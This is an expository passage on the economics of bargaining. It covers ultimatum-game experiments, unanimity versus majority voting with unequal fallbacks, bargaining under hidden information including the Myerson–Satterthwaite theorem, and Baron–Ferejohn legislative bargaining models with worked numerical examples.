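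Competition had a weaker effect on the 18 Helsinki students in Halko and Seppälä's experiment. The average offer out of 12 euros fell only from 3.61 to 3.22 when a second responder competed for the same share. Each student proposed just once under competition, so they had little chance to learn how low an offer they could make.

When the same students needed both responders to accept, proposers offered 2.64 to each, or 5.28 in all. Adding a second responder therefore reduced what the proposer gave away when the second could replace the first, and raised it when both had to accept. Eight of the 18 proposals failed under the unanimity rule, seven of them because only one responder refused.

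### Unequal fallbacks under unanimity and majority rule

A majority rule makes group members replaceable in the same way, since a proposer can leave out anyone whose vote she doesn't need. This matters most when some members have more to fall back on than others. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, give the example of a bankrupt firm whose creditors negotiate a plan to keep it running. If the talks fail, a court may order its liquidation, and creditors with high-priority claims receive more than the rest.

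In one bargaining model, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the talks collapse with a fixed probability and each member gets his fallback. If the talks continue, a proposer is again chosen at random.

Suppose three members divide 100, the chance of collapse is one third, and the fallbacks are 0 for A, 0 for B and 50 for C. Under unanimity, each member expects his fallback plus an equal share of what agreement adds. Agreement adds 50, so A and B expect 16.7 each and C expects 66.7. The chance of collapse does not affect these averages, but a smaller chance reduces the proposer's advantage.

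Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote, so she makes an offer to the player who will accept the least. In equilibrium, A and B each need at least 25 to vote yes, and C needs at least 33.3. When A proposes, she gives B 25, keeps 75 and leaves C nothing. When B proposes, he gives A 25 and also leaves C nothing. C gets 75 if he is randomly chosen to propose and nothing otherwise, which averages 25. A and B average 37.5 each.

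Because of C's fallback, the others would have to offer him too much to win his vote. He would be better off if the talks collapsed, but he would still vote for an offer of 34, because if he refused, the talks would continue with a probability of two thirds and he would then probably get nothing. Miller and colleagues show that a majority can therefore pass agreements that leave even their supporters worse off than a collapse would. Under unanimity, the members agree only if the pie is at least as large as the sum of their fallbacks.

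Groups may choose their negotiators to suit the voting rule, as in a 2010 model by Bård Harstad. When a large majority must agree, voters elect a representative who is reluctant to change the status quo, because he gets a better deal. When a small majority is enough, they elect someone eager for agreement, who is less likely to be left out of the majority.

Miller and colleagues tested their model on 240 students in Bilbao, half under each rule. The students divided 100 tokens in groups of three, with a one-third chance that bargaining would collapse after each failure. The predicted payoffs are averages over who gets to propose.

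| Fallbacks | Predicted payoffs under unanimity | Predicted payoffs under majority rule | First proposals that passed (unanimity, majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 46%, 77% |
| 0, 20, 40 | 13, 33, 53 | 43, 34, 24 | 30%, 78% |
| 0, 0, 60 | 13, 13, 73 | 38, 38, 25 | 38%, 79% |

Under unanimity, the member with the highest fallback received the largest offers and earned the most, as predicted. According to a University of Nottingham summary, such members also demanded more when they proposed. Under majority rule, the others left this member out significantly more often, but he earned significantly less only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60.

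Most first proposals failed under unanimity, although the theory predicted that all would pass. More failed when fallbacks differed than when they were equal. Proposers generally divided the money more evenly among those they included than the theory predicted, and proposals close to the theoretical ones often failed. Some voters refused offers worth more to them than what they could expect from further bargaining.

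### Earned fallbacks and earned roles

Players may think a fallback entitles them to a larger share, as well as giving them bargaining power. Miller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Daniel Diermeier and Sean Gailmard, in which three players had a single round to agree. With only one round, the share needed to win a vote depends only on the voter's own fallback, so the proposer's fallback should not affect her demand. But proposers with higher fallbacks demanded more, and responders were more willing to accept large demands from them.

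If people think this way, it should matter whether a player earned his fallback or the experimenter assigned it. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had players earn theirs. In about a quarter of cases, one player's fallback was worth more than half the pie, so he would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split. Some pairs bargained freely, and others made simultaneous demands. Players still responded less to their bargaining positions than the theory predicts, so earning a fallback evidently doesn't make people use it fully.

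Earning the right to propose has a clearer effect. Equal splits were rare when players bought their roles at auction. Güth and Kocher also describe a 1996 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and others in which whoever scored better in a quiz became the proposer. Equal splits again became less common, and proposers' judgements of what was fair shifted in their own favour. Because the quiz created no wealth, a high score entitled a proposer to the role but not to any particular share.

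Rodriguez-Lara had 288 students in Alicante answer 20 questions, and each correct answer added money to a pot that two of them then divided. Chance determined the value of a correct answer, which was 150 pesetas for proposers and 100, 150 or 200 for responders. If both answered ten correctly and the responder's rate was 200, the responder had contributed 2,000 of the 3,500 pesetas, although the two had done equally well. Rodriguez-Lara measured contributions by correct answers, which players could control, but the findings also hold when contributions are measured in money.

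Each pair played the ultimatum game and a *no-veto-cost game*, in which a refusal destroys only the proposer's share. The responder receives the offer either way, so the offer is also his fallback. A responder who cares only about money has no reason to refuse, and a selfish proposer who knows this offers him the minimum.

Proposers in both games offered more to responders who had contributed more. Responders demanded shares in line with their contributions only in the no-veto-cost game, and only when they played it first. When they played it after the ultimatum game, they usually demanded more than they had contributed. In the ultimatum game, where refusing meant losing their own share, their demands did not follow their contributions.

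## What happens when the parties do not know each other's stakes?

A landowner seldom knows how much a builder expects to earn from a project. When she doesn't know, she often accepts a low offer because it might be a fair share of a small profit. A builder who doesn't know the lowest price she would accept may offer too little and lose a deal that would have left both better off.

### When the responder cannot see the pie

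In *Information in Ultimatum Games* (Croson 1996), students at Harvard divided 10 dollars, each playing only once. Proposers offered an average of 4.50 dollars when responders knew the total and 3.57 when responders saw only the amount they would get. Informed responders refused 2 of 28 offers and uninformed ones refused 1 of 26, so hiding the total let proposers offer almost a dollar less on average without more refusals.

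Croson then asked the uninformed responders how large they thought the pie was. Excluding one guess of $50, their average guess was $7.46, and the average offer was 48% of that. A low offer therefore looked to many of them like an equal split. But they guessed after seeing their offers, so a low offer may itself have led them to imagine a small pie.

The wording of an offer mattered too. In another version, responders knew that the pie was $10, but proposers had to state their offers as percentages. Responders refused 21% of offers, although the average offer was still $4.20. They could easily have worked out the dollar amount, so the percentage probably made them think about their share.

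In *An experimental investigation of ultimatum games* (1995), Croson, Straub and Murnighan asked people to respond to a range of offers and found them much readier to accept very low ones when they did not know the size of the pie. Amnon Rapoport and colleagues told responders the range of possible pies and widened it without changing the average. Proposers offered less as the range widened, and responders accepted these smaller offers more often.

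Mitzkewitz and Nagel (1993), in *Experimental Results on Ultimatum Games with Incomplete Information*, also told responders the probability of each possible pie size but not the actual size. In their "offer game", the proposer names the amount the responder would get. In their "demand game", the proposer names the amount they would keep, so the responder does not know how much would be left. Game theory predicts nearly the same results in both games, but players behaved significantly differently in the two over eight rounds against changing opponents.

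Hidden information also lets people choose a convenient definition of fairness. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, had players divide 100 chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. If the chips are worth more to the proposer, she has to give away 75 to equalize the money. An even split of the chips sounds fair but leaves her with three times as much money as the responder. Offers generally followed whichever definition suited the proposer. Responders were more likely to refuse an unequal division of money when the proposer had made it knowingly than when she clearly had not intended it.

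Because these experiments used different games, they cannot show how much each side's ignorance matters. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, used one game and varied whether each side knew the other's stakes. A buyer makes a single offer for a good that is worth 70 or 90 to her and costs the seller 10 or 30, with even chances. The buyer always knows her own value, and the seller always knows the cost. The 374 participants played 30 rounds, and the table covers the last ten.

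| Who knows the other's figure | Buyer's share of the pie (%) | Seller's share (%) | Offers refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.2 | 39.0 | 11.8 |
| Only the seller | 53.8 | 35.1 | 11.1 |
| Only the buyer | 54.9 | 34.5 | 10.6 |
| Neither | 54.2 | 31.9 | 13.9 |

The shares add up to less than 100% because of the refusals. The gap between buyers' and sellers' shares grew from about 10 percentage points when both knew everything to 22 when neither knew the other's figure, while refusals hardly changed.

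Buyers who valued the good at 90 caused much of this. When the seller could not see their value, they offered about as little as buyers who valued it at 70. Sellers overestimated the chance that a low offer came from a buyer with the lower value. Huang and colleagues suggest that sellers want to believe they are being treated fairly because that belief makes it easier to take the money. Sellers with a cost of 30 were also 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer didn't know their cost either.

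Sellers earned more when they knew the buyer's value. Buyers never gained from knowing the seller's cost, and they did worse with that knowledge if the seller also knew the buyer's value.

Proposers also pretend that a large pie is small when they face more than one person. In *Two-level ultimatum bargaining with incomplete information* (Guth, Huck and Ockenfels, 1996), one player made an offer to two others, who then had to divide it between themselves. Only the first player knew whether the pie was large or small. Most first players with the large pie offered two thirds of the small one, the amount that would have given all three players equal shares if the pie had been small.

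### Answering without seeing the offer

In the *Yes-No game*, the responder accepts or refuses before learning the offer. He can still veto the deal, but he cannot punish a low offer in particular, so the proposer gains nothing by offering more. If every possible offer is positive, the standard prediction is the same as in the ultimatum game.

Güth, Levati and colleagues (2005), in *Buying a pig in a poke*, found that proposers were greedier than in the ordinary ultimatum game, and that responders expected this but accepted anyway. According to Güth and Kocher, offers in the first laboratory study still exceeded what people give in the dictator game.

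Güth and Kirchkamp (2012), in *Will you accept without knowing what?*, ran the game with 1,175 newspaper readers, business executives and students. Most made decisions for both a 100-euro and a 1,000-euro pie. On average, they offered 37.6% of the smaller pie and 36.4% of the larger, and they refused in 6.6% and 4.5% of cases. Students in the laboratory hardly ever refused.

These offers are not far below the 40% typical of the ordinary game, which suggests that fear of refusal was not the main reason for them. But the experimenters paid only a few participants, chosen at random, so generosity cost people little on average. The refusals are more surprising, since responders could not know what they were refusing. Güth and Kocher think some responders refuse on behalf of all responders, hoping that an occasional refusal will restrain proposers.

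### Ignorance as an excuse

Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer may gain from being visibly uninformed, because the better-informed side must then take responsibility for avoiding a breakdown. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested this with proposers who did not know how their offers would affect the responder.

Each proposer chose between two options. One always paid her more, but chance determined whether it was also better for the responder or much worse for him. In the worse case, she got 6 euros and he got 1. The responder always knew which case applied. When the proposer knew too, 11 of 16 responders accepted the 6–1 division. When she could not know, 15 of 16 did. Proposers took advantage of this, and 15 of 16 offered 6–1 without knowing it, while 9 of 16 offered it knowingly.

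In another version, proposers could learn the responder's stakes for free, and about a quarter chose not to. Responders accepted a 6–1 split from 7 of 12 proposers who had declined to look and from 14 of 35 who had looked, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger when attempts to look failed half the time, so that responders could not tell whether an uninformed proposer had tried. They then accepted from 21 of 31 uninformed proposers and 8 of 20 informed ones. Deliberate ignorance thus seems to help proposers most when responders cannot tell that it is deliberate.

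### When the proposer cannot see the responder's fallback

The proposer's lack of information threatens agreement when a responder may have a better alternative to the proposer's offer, though it hardly did in the cases so far.

Suppose the builder's project will bring in 100, and the landowner's fallback is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 45. Only he knows his fallback, and he accepts any offer that at least matches it. The builder's average earnings rise with her offer up to 45, as they did when a rejection threshold was hidden in the same way. She therefore offers 45, which he always accepts, and keeps 55.

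Now suppose she needs the consent of two such landowners, whose fallbacks are independent. Each accepts an offer of x with probability x/45, so if she offers x to both, she earns (100 − 2x) × (x/45)² on average.

| Offer to each landowner | She keeps | Chance that both accept | Her average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 100% | 10.0 |
| 40 | 20 | 79% | 15.8 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 55% | 18.3 |
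| 25 | 50 | 31% | 15.4 |

The proposer's best offer is a third of the pie to each of the other two parties, and unequal offers do no better. The project then fails 45% of the time, even though the two fallbacks never add up to more than 90 of the 100 available, so an agreement would always leave something to share. If the parties always agreed, they would gain an average of 55 over their fallbacks. With her best offer, they gain only about 37.

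She could guarantee success by paying each landowner 45, but she would keep only 10, so she prefers to gamble. A neutral planner who cared only about the total gain could simply set the price at 45. The deal can fail because she wants to keep more for herself and doesn't know the landowners' stakes. Sometimes no price is acceptable in every case, and then even a neutral planner cannot prevent some worthwhile deals from failing.

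### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, considers a seller who owns something that a buyer might want. Each knows what it is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of what it might be worth to the other. The ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can produce a sale in every worthwhile case if both must be willing to take part, each acts in their own interest, and no outsider adds money.

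The theorem covers every possible way of bargaining. Under any set of rules, each person's behaviour depends on their valuation, so a planner could ask both people for their valuations and carry out what they would have done under those rules. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which people report their valuations honestly.

Suppose the land is worth 70 to the builder and 40 to the landowner. The builder would like to understate her value to get a lower price. A procedure can remove this temptation by charging her the lowest value at which she would still have got the land, which is 40. The landowner would like to overstate his value, so the procedure has to pay him the highest value at which he would still have sold, which is 70. She pays 40 and he receives 70, so someone else has to supply the missing 30. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any other arrangement that gets both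 to take part and report honestly, and produces a sale whenever one is worthwhile, also runs short of money on average.

The loss need not be large. If both valuations are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25. Sales then happen 28% of the time instead of 50%, but the parties still get 84% of the possible benefit because the missed sales are those with the least to gain.

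The result depends on its assumptions:

- If the ranges do not overlap, one price can suit everybody. In Huang and colleagues' game, the good is always worth at least 70 to the buyer and never costs the seller more than 30, so a price of 50 would always work. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the refusals there.
- If the parties must accept a procedure before they learn their own valuations, or if somebody can force them to take part, a suitable procedure can be fully efficient. The right to refuse after learning one's valuation is essential to the theorem.
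- If the valuations are related, a procedure can use one person's report to check the other's.
- Ownership matters as well. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with roughly equal shares in a business can dissolve the partnership efficiently. Each might turn out to be the buyer or the seller, so none has a clear reason to exaggerate in one direction.

### When many people must consent

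Competition among many buyers and sellers reduces this problem because no single person's consent is necessary, but requiring everyone's consent makes it much worse. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990), George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that as more people must agree, the chance that a joint project goes ahead can fall towards zero, even when the project is almost certainly worthwhile.

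Suppose each landowner's fallback is again somewhere between 0 and 45, but the project now brings in 30 for each landowner whose land it needs. Since the average fallback is 22.5, a project that needs many landowners is almost always worthwhile, but the builder can't pay everyone 45.

| Landowners who must agree | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Chance that it goes ahead if the builder offers each of them 30 | Chance under the best possible procedure |
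|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 78% | 44% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 2% | under 9% |

Even when the builder gives away the whole pie, as in the third column, one landowner with a fallback above 30 is enough to stop the project. A procedure could pay more to landowners with higher fallbacks, but it would have to rely on what they report. A landowner with a fallback of 10 can claim that it is 40, and only the risk that his claim will stop the project deters him. With two landowners this risk is considerable. With hundreds, one person's claim almost never decides the outcome, so each can safely claim nearly 45. The procedure then has to pay everyone nearly that much to keep them honest, but the project brings in only 30 per landowner.

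The conclusion fails if the project is valuable enough to pay every landowner the highest possible fallback. It also depends on the landowners' fallbacks being independent and on each landowner having a veto. If the builder could leave out the few most expensive landowners, or if a vote could bind them, she could offer a price that most would accept.

### Delay as proof of a strong position

Since anyone can claim a high fallback, a landowner who really has one needs a way to prove it. He can do this by waiting, if he loses less by waiting than a bluffing landowner would.

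Suppose the landowner's fallback is an income from the land, worth either 0 or 45 in total, which he keeps until he sells. The builder would pay 30 if she knew it was 0 and 60 if she knew it was 45. She could offer 30 now or 60 after a delay. For the two types of landowner to choose differently, the delay must be long enough to halve the value of a payment. A landowner with no income then gains nothing by waiting, because the later 60 is worth only 30 to him today. A landowner with the income turns down 30 now because waiting gives him income worth 22.5 and then a payment worth 30, for a total of 52.5.

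If money loses 2% of its value a month, the wait lasts nearly three years. Agreement with this landowner would have added 55 to the value of his land, and the delay destroys half of that. A strike can work the same way. A firm that claims it can't afford higher wages will lose less from a stoppage if the claim is true, so enduring one gives the union some evidence that it is.

In Rubinstein's model, where both sides know everything, they agree at once. When they do not know each other's stakes, a party may delay to signal its own. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Anat Admati and Motty Perry, 1987) shows that this delay can persist however quickly the parties are able to reply, in a model where players choose how long to wait before they answer. The delay persists because the signal depends on how much time passes, not how many offers they make.

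A proposer's inability to commit to her offer can also encourage refusals. After the two landowners turn down 33.3, the builder knows that at least one may have a higher fallback, and she would like to offer more. Landowners who expect this may refuse 33.3 even if it would suit them. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2023), by Nageeb Ali, Navin Kartik and Andreas Kleiner, examines repeated proposals to a single veto holder whose preferences the proposer does not know. When both sides are patient, one possible outcome is that the proposer loses most of her bargaining power. Under some conditions, though, she can do as well as if she could commit to her offers, by first settling with the types of veto holder who have less to gain.

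### Hidden fallbacks in groups

Whether a group member wants others to think he would do well without a deal depends on the voting rule. In *Legislative Bargaining with Private Information*, David Piazolo and Christoph Vanberg analyse a three-person game in which one person makes proposals over two rounds and the other two privately know what they would get if the talks broke down. Under unanimity, the proposer has to satisfy both responders, so each gains by appearing to have a high fallback. A responder therefore has a reason to reject even an acceptable first proposal, in order to get a better second one.

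Under majority rule, a responder who seems to need a large share risks being left out, as in Miller and colleagues' experiment with public fallbacks, so voting no to appear strong would hurt him. Unanimity removes that risk, so proposers must offer more for each vote and disagreement is more likely.

A veto holder seems to care much more about his own share than about anyone else's. Güth and Kocher describe a 1998 experiment by Güth and Eric van Damme in which a proposer divided money among herself, a responder with a veto and a third person with no say. In some versions, the responder knew only his own share, or only the third person's, when he decided whether to accept. Neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third person.

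### Proposals that the responder cannot judge

Hiding the size of the pie made responders more willing to accept because it concealed only what the proposer would gain. They knew their own payoff, or at least knew they could not lose money by accepting. But a legislator who votes for a bill he doesn't understand may end up worse off than under the existing law.

Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) model this situation in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. The proposer knows which policies are feasible and proposes one. The responder sometimes understands the proposal and sometimes doesn't, and the proposer can't tell whether he does. He has to consider why she chose this policy over the others.

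In one example, each feasible policy has a random value x, which averages 1. The proposer gets x and the responder gets 2 − x, but both get 0 if the responder refuses. About 86% of policies benefit both, so the responder would approve one picked at random. But the proposer can pick the policy with the highest x. With three policies, the highest x averages 1.83, so the responder still gains on average by approving. With four, it averages 2.08, so a responder who never understands proposals would lose on average by approving and should refuse.

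Now suppose there are eight policies and he understands a proposal one time in four. If he approved everything he didn't understand, the proposer would choose her own favourite too often, and he would lose on average. If he refused everything he didn't understand, only policies he understood and liked could pass. She would then propose a policy that was good for him whenever she had one, so refusing the proposals he didn't understand would be a mistake. In equilibrium he therefore approves about 17% of the proposals he doesn't understand.

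About 84% of her proposals would benefit both, yet only 34% pass. As the number of feasible policies grows, almost every proposal benefits both, but he finds them harder to trust, and the approval rate falls towards 25%, the share he understands.

This distrust also hurts the proposer. Her average payoff is 0.58 and the responder's is 0.10. If she could bind herself to propose only policies that benefit both, they would get 1.47 and 0.53. Even letting chance pick a policy would raise her payoff to 0.90 and his to 1.03. Both can also gain if the responder understands proposals more often, mainly because more of them then pass. Ali and colleagues suggest that this is why lobbyists educate regulators, even though a better-informed regulator is harder to fool. Offering the responder a menu of policies can also help, but only if the menu is broad enough. A narrow menu can make him less likely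 to agree than a single proposal would.

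## What does theory predict when everyone must agree?

When members of a group hide how much they stand to gain or lose, a unanimity rule can stop projects that would benefit everyone. The standard theory of group bargaining leaves this problem out by assuming that everyone knows the amount to be divided, the rules and how patient the others are. It predicts that members will agree at once on nearly equal shares, provided they ignore how earlier rounds went. If they can respond to earlier rounds, almost any division is possible.

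### The Baron–Ferejohn model

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, studied legislators who each want money for their own district. Earlier theorists had looked for a division that no majority would vote to replace, but none exists. If three members plan to split 100 as 50–50–0, the first and third both prefer 60–0–40, and another majority prefers some other split to that one. Baron and Ferejohn got a prediction by specifying who may make proposals and how the members vote on them.

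In each round, a random draw picks one of the n members to propose a division, and everyone votes on it. If enough members accept, the game ends. If not, the pie shrinks to a fraction δ of its size, and a new draw picks the next proposer, who may be the same person. There is no last round. The students in Miller and colleagues' experiment, who had unequal fallbacks, bargained in much the same way, except that the pie did not shrink and their talks could collapse instead.

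The usual solution is a *stationary equilibrium*, in which each member behaves the same way in the same situation, whatever happened earlier. Suppose three members divide 100 and δ = 0.9, so 90 will be left if a proposal fails. The members are alike and none knows who will propose next, so each expects a third of the 90. A responder therefore accepts 30 and refuses anything less.

Under unanimity, the proposer needs both other votes, so she gives each of the other members 30 and keeps 40. Under majority rule, she needs only one other vote, so she gives 30 to one member, chosen at random, and keeps 70, leaving the third with nothing. Miller and Vanberg derive both results in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. In general, the proposer gives δ/n of the pie to each responder whose vote she needs and keeps the rest. The table uses δ = 0.9.

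| Members | Rule | Proposer keeps | Each paid responder gets | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Unanimity | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | Majority | 70 | 30 | 1 |
| 9 | Unanimity | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 9 | Majority | 60 | 10 | 4 |

In an ultimatum game with two responders, the proposer kept 98. Here she keeps 40, because after a refusal any player might be drawn to make the next offer. Under unanimity, her share exceeds each responder's by exactly 1 − δ of the pie, which is what the group would lose by waiting a round.

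In this model, a veto guarantees each member a share but does not raise anyone's expected payoff. Before the first proposer is drawn, each of the three members expects 33.3 under either unanimity or majority rule. Under unanimity, a member gets 40 if he proposes and 30 otherwise. Under majority rule, he is equally likely to get 70, 30 or nothing. A member who dislikes risk would therefore prefer unanimity, but a responder whose vote the proposer needs gets 30 under both rules. The least he will accept is what he expects to get after refusing, and a veto does not raise that amount when everyone else has one too.

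Unanimity doesn't delay agreement in this model either. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) write in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* that models of this type typically predict immediate agreement in every stationary equilibrium, whatever the voting rule and the number of members. Laboratory groups do not behave as these models predict.

### Who proposes next

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, compares drawing the next proposer at random with letting the first member to refuse propose next. Refusing is more attractive under the second rule because the refuser is certain to propose. With three members and δ = 0.9, that rule gives each responder 32.1 and the proposer 35.7.

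If the members propose in a fixed rotation, the stationary shares are in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², as Binmore and colleagues report, or 36.9, 33.2 and 29.9. If the first offer is refused, the second member proposes next and gets 36.9 a round later, which is worth 33.2 now. The third member moves up to second place and gets 33.2 a round later, which is worth 29.9 now. Under all three procedures, the split approaches equality as δ approaches 1.

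The order of proposers matters far more under majority rule. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power*, show that if members can partly predict who will propose next, the first proposer can take the whole pie. In a fixed rotation of three, she offers nothing to anyone, and the third member votes for this. If he refused, the second member would propose and could get the first member's vote for nothing in the same way, so the third would still get nothing, whereas with a veto he would get 29.9.

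### Patience and the chance to propose

Some members may be more patient than others, or more likely to propose. Ray's equations for the random draw assume that they are all alike, but the same reasoning extends to members who differ. Let v be the share that a member expects before the draw, p his chance of proposing and δ his own discount factor. Under unanimity, every proposer must give him δv, because he could get that by refusing. When he proposes, he keeps δv himself, plus the amount S that is left after everyone has received what they could get by waiting. So

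v = δv + pS

which gives v = pS / (1 − δ). S is the same for everyone, so the members' expected shares are proportional to p / (1 − δ).

| Chances of proposing (%) | Discount factors | Expected shares (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 | 50, 25, 25 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 50, 50, 0 |

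In the third row, the patient member loses half as much by waiting as the others do and gets twice as much as each of them. In the last row, the third member can block every proposal but never makes one, so he gets nothing. He is in the same position as the responder in an ultimatum game, even though his refusal doesn't end the talks.

Under majority rule, a better chance of proposing can reduce a member's share. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, a set of class notes on the 1989 article, gives the reason. A member who is likely to propose next has more to gain by refusing, so proposers seek votes from members who will accept less. Suppose three members have at most two rounds to divide 100, which shrinks to 90 after the first round (δ = 0.9), and their chances of proposing are 40%, 30% and 30%. The last proposer can take all 90, so the members expect 36, 27 and 27 if the first proposal fails. Under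 unanimity, the first proposer must offer the others these amounts, and the members average 40, 30 and 30. Under majority rule, she needs only one other vote, so she offers 27 to a member with a 30% chance. The member with the 40% chance gets nothing unless he proposes, so he averages 29.2 and the other two average 35.4 each.

### Why almost any division is possible

Rubinstein's two-player game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, and its strategies turn out to be stationary. With three or more players, the equilibrium is unique only if theorists assume stationarity. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing and all must agree. If the discount factor δ is at least one half, every division is an equilibrium outcome.

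Suppose the builder and two landowners all expect a division of 10 for her, 10 for the first landowner and 80 for the second, and again δ = 0.9. She would like to propose 34–33–33. But everyone expects that if a proposer asks for more than her expected share, a player she offered less than half will get the entire pie in the next round. If that player is the first landowner, getting 100 next round is worth 90 to him now, so he refuses the 33 and the builder gets nothing. She does better by proposing 10–10–80, which the landowners accept because refusing would only bring the same division a round later.

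The others must then be willing to let the first landowner have all 100, and the same rule gives them reason to do so. If the next proposer tries to keep something for himself, one of the other two expects to get the whole pie by refusing, so the proposer gains nothing by departing from the plan. A player with no share also loses nothing by accepting it. All the threats are credible, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

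If the proposer keeps anything, there is always another player who can be rewarded for refusing. The other two share less than 100, so at least one of them gets less than 50, and the whole pie next round is worth at least 50 to him. With n players, the same argument needs a discount factor δ above 1/(n − 1), so with eleven players just over 0.1 is enough. Ray gives this condition for a game in which the refuser proposes next, presenting a version of the argument due to Herrero and Shaked and citing Herrero's 1985 work.

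The argument fails for two players because a proposer can always offer more than the reward is worth now. The most a lone responder could hope for next round is 100, worth 90 now, so the builder can secure 10 by offering him slightly more than 90. That limits what he can hope for, and repeating the reasoning, as in Shaked and Sutton's proof, raises her guaranteed share to Rubinstein's 52.6. With two responders, she would have to offer each of them more than 90 from a pie of 100, so this reasoning cannot guarantee her a share.

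Ray points out that these rewards can also support wasteful equilibria, in which members may let several proposals fail because anyone who tries to settle sooner would get nothing. Majority rule has the same problem, but only if members are more patient. According to the class notes, Baron and Ferejohn showed that with five or more members, any division can be an equilibrium under majority rule if δ exceeds (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)). For five members this threshold is 0.875, whereas 0.25 is enough under unanimity.

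A member with a veto might get the whole pie or nothing, and subgame perfection does not determine which. A member who gets nothing can still refuse, but he expects to get nothing later if he does.

### Ignoring the past

Theorists most often respond by considering only stationary equilibria. In the example, the first landowner refused 33 because the builder had departed from the plan. In a stationary equilibrium, the minimum a responder will accept cannot depend on what the proposer was supposed to offer, so nobody can expect a special reward for refusing, and the Baron–Ferejohn game again gives 40–30–30. Members may still use any other strategy, but none would gain by doing so.

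This is simple and suits members who have never dealt with each other. To use Shaked's rewards, a group would have to agree on whom to reward after every possible proposal, which would be hard for people who cannot agree on a division.

But stationarity also restricts what people believe. Binmore and colleagues give the example of a player who is supposed to offer equal shares but has demanded a 60–40 split every time so far. Under stationarity, her opponent still expects her to offer equal shares next. They think this is hard to justify even with two players. The assumption rules out both learning from experience and reputations, which often matter when the same parties meet again.

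Binmore showed that a weaker condition leads to the same division when players propose in rotation. Expectations about the future need only be continuous, meaning that a small change in a proposal changes those expectations only slightly. Shaked's example violates this condition, because a landowner's expected share can rise to 100 when the builder asks for 11 instead of 10.

Assuming stationarity does not always give a clear answer either. In *Delay, multiplicity, and non-existence of equilibrium in unanimity bargaining games*, Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski show that when the refuser's identity affects who proposes next, equilibrium may involve delay, may not be unique and may not exist. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) re-examine the version of Baron and Ferejohn's model in which members can amend a proposal before the final vote. In the class of stationary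 equilibria they consider, delays tend to be longer and shares less equal than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

### Letting satisfied players leave

Another solution changes the rules instead of the strategies. In *Multilateral Bargaining*, Krishna and Serrano (1996) let a responder who accepts his share take it and leave while the others bargain over what remains. This game has only one equilibrium division, even when players can base their actions on earlier play.

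Suppose the builder proposes 34–33–33 and the second landowner takes his 33 and leaves. If the first landowner refuses, he and the builder play Rubinstein's two-player game over the remaining 67. The landowner proposes first, a round later, and keeps 52.6% of the 67, or 35.3. That is worth 31.7 now, so he accepts the 33. Nobody can promise him the whole pie as a reward for refusing, because the second landowner has already taken a third of it.

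The same comparison gives the equilibrium. If the builder keeps x and offers the first landowner y, the landowner can refuse and get a share of x + y that is worth δ(x + y)/(1 + δ) to him now. He accepts when y is at least that much, which simplifies to y ≥ δx. The builder therefore offers each landowner δ times what she keeps, and the shares are 35.7, 32.1 and 32.1. Ray's stationary solution gives the same division when the first refuser proposes next.

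In Suh and Wen's *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2003), players bargain through a chain of two-person negotiations. In each, one player leaves with an agreed share and the other moves on to the next. The model has a single equilibrium, and its outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the players become more patient.

Exit removes part of the difficulty of a unanimity rule. A landowner who leaves with 33 must be paid even if the other landowner never agrees, although the pie exists only if both consent, so someone has to pay him in advance or guarantee his share. A builder with enough cash can do this by buying the first plot outright. Countries negotiating a treaty that takes effect only when all have signed usually cannot do the same, because their shares come from the treaty itself.

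The result also requires everyone to see the whole proposal. In Baliga and Serrano (2001), *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, responders learn only their own shares, and the game again has several equilibrium outcomes. Baliga and Serrano apply the model to negotiations under joint and several liability, where a claimant can recover the full damages from any one of the people responsible.

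### When only one member has a veto

In many organisations, only some members can block a decision. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, while the ten elected members cannot. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, recalls that delegates of smaller countries at the founding conference in 1945 feared that a right to block decisions would in practice let its holders impose the ones they wanted.

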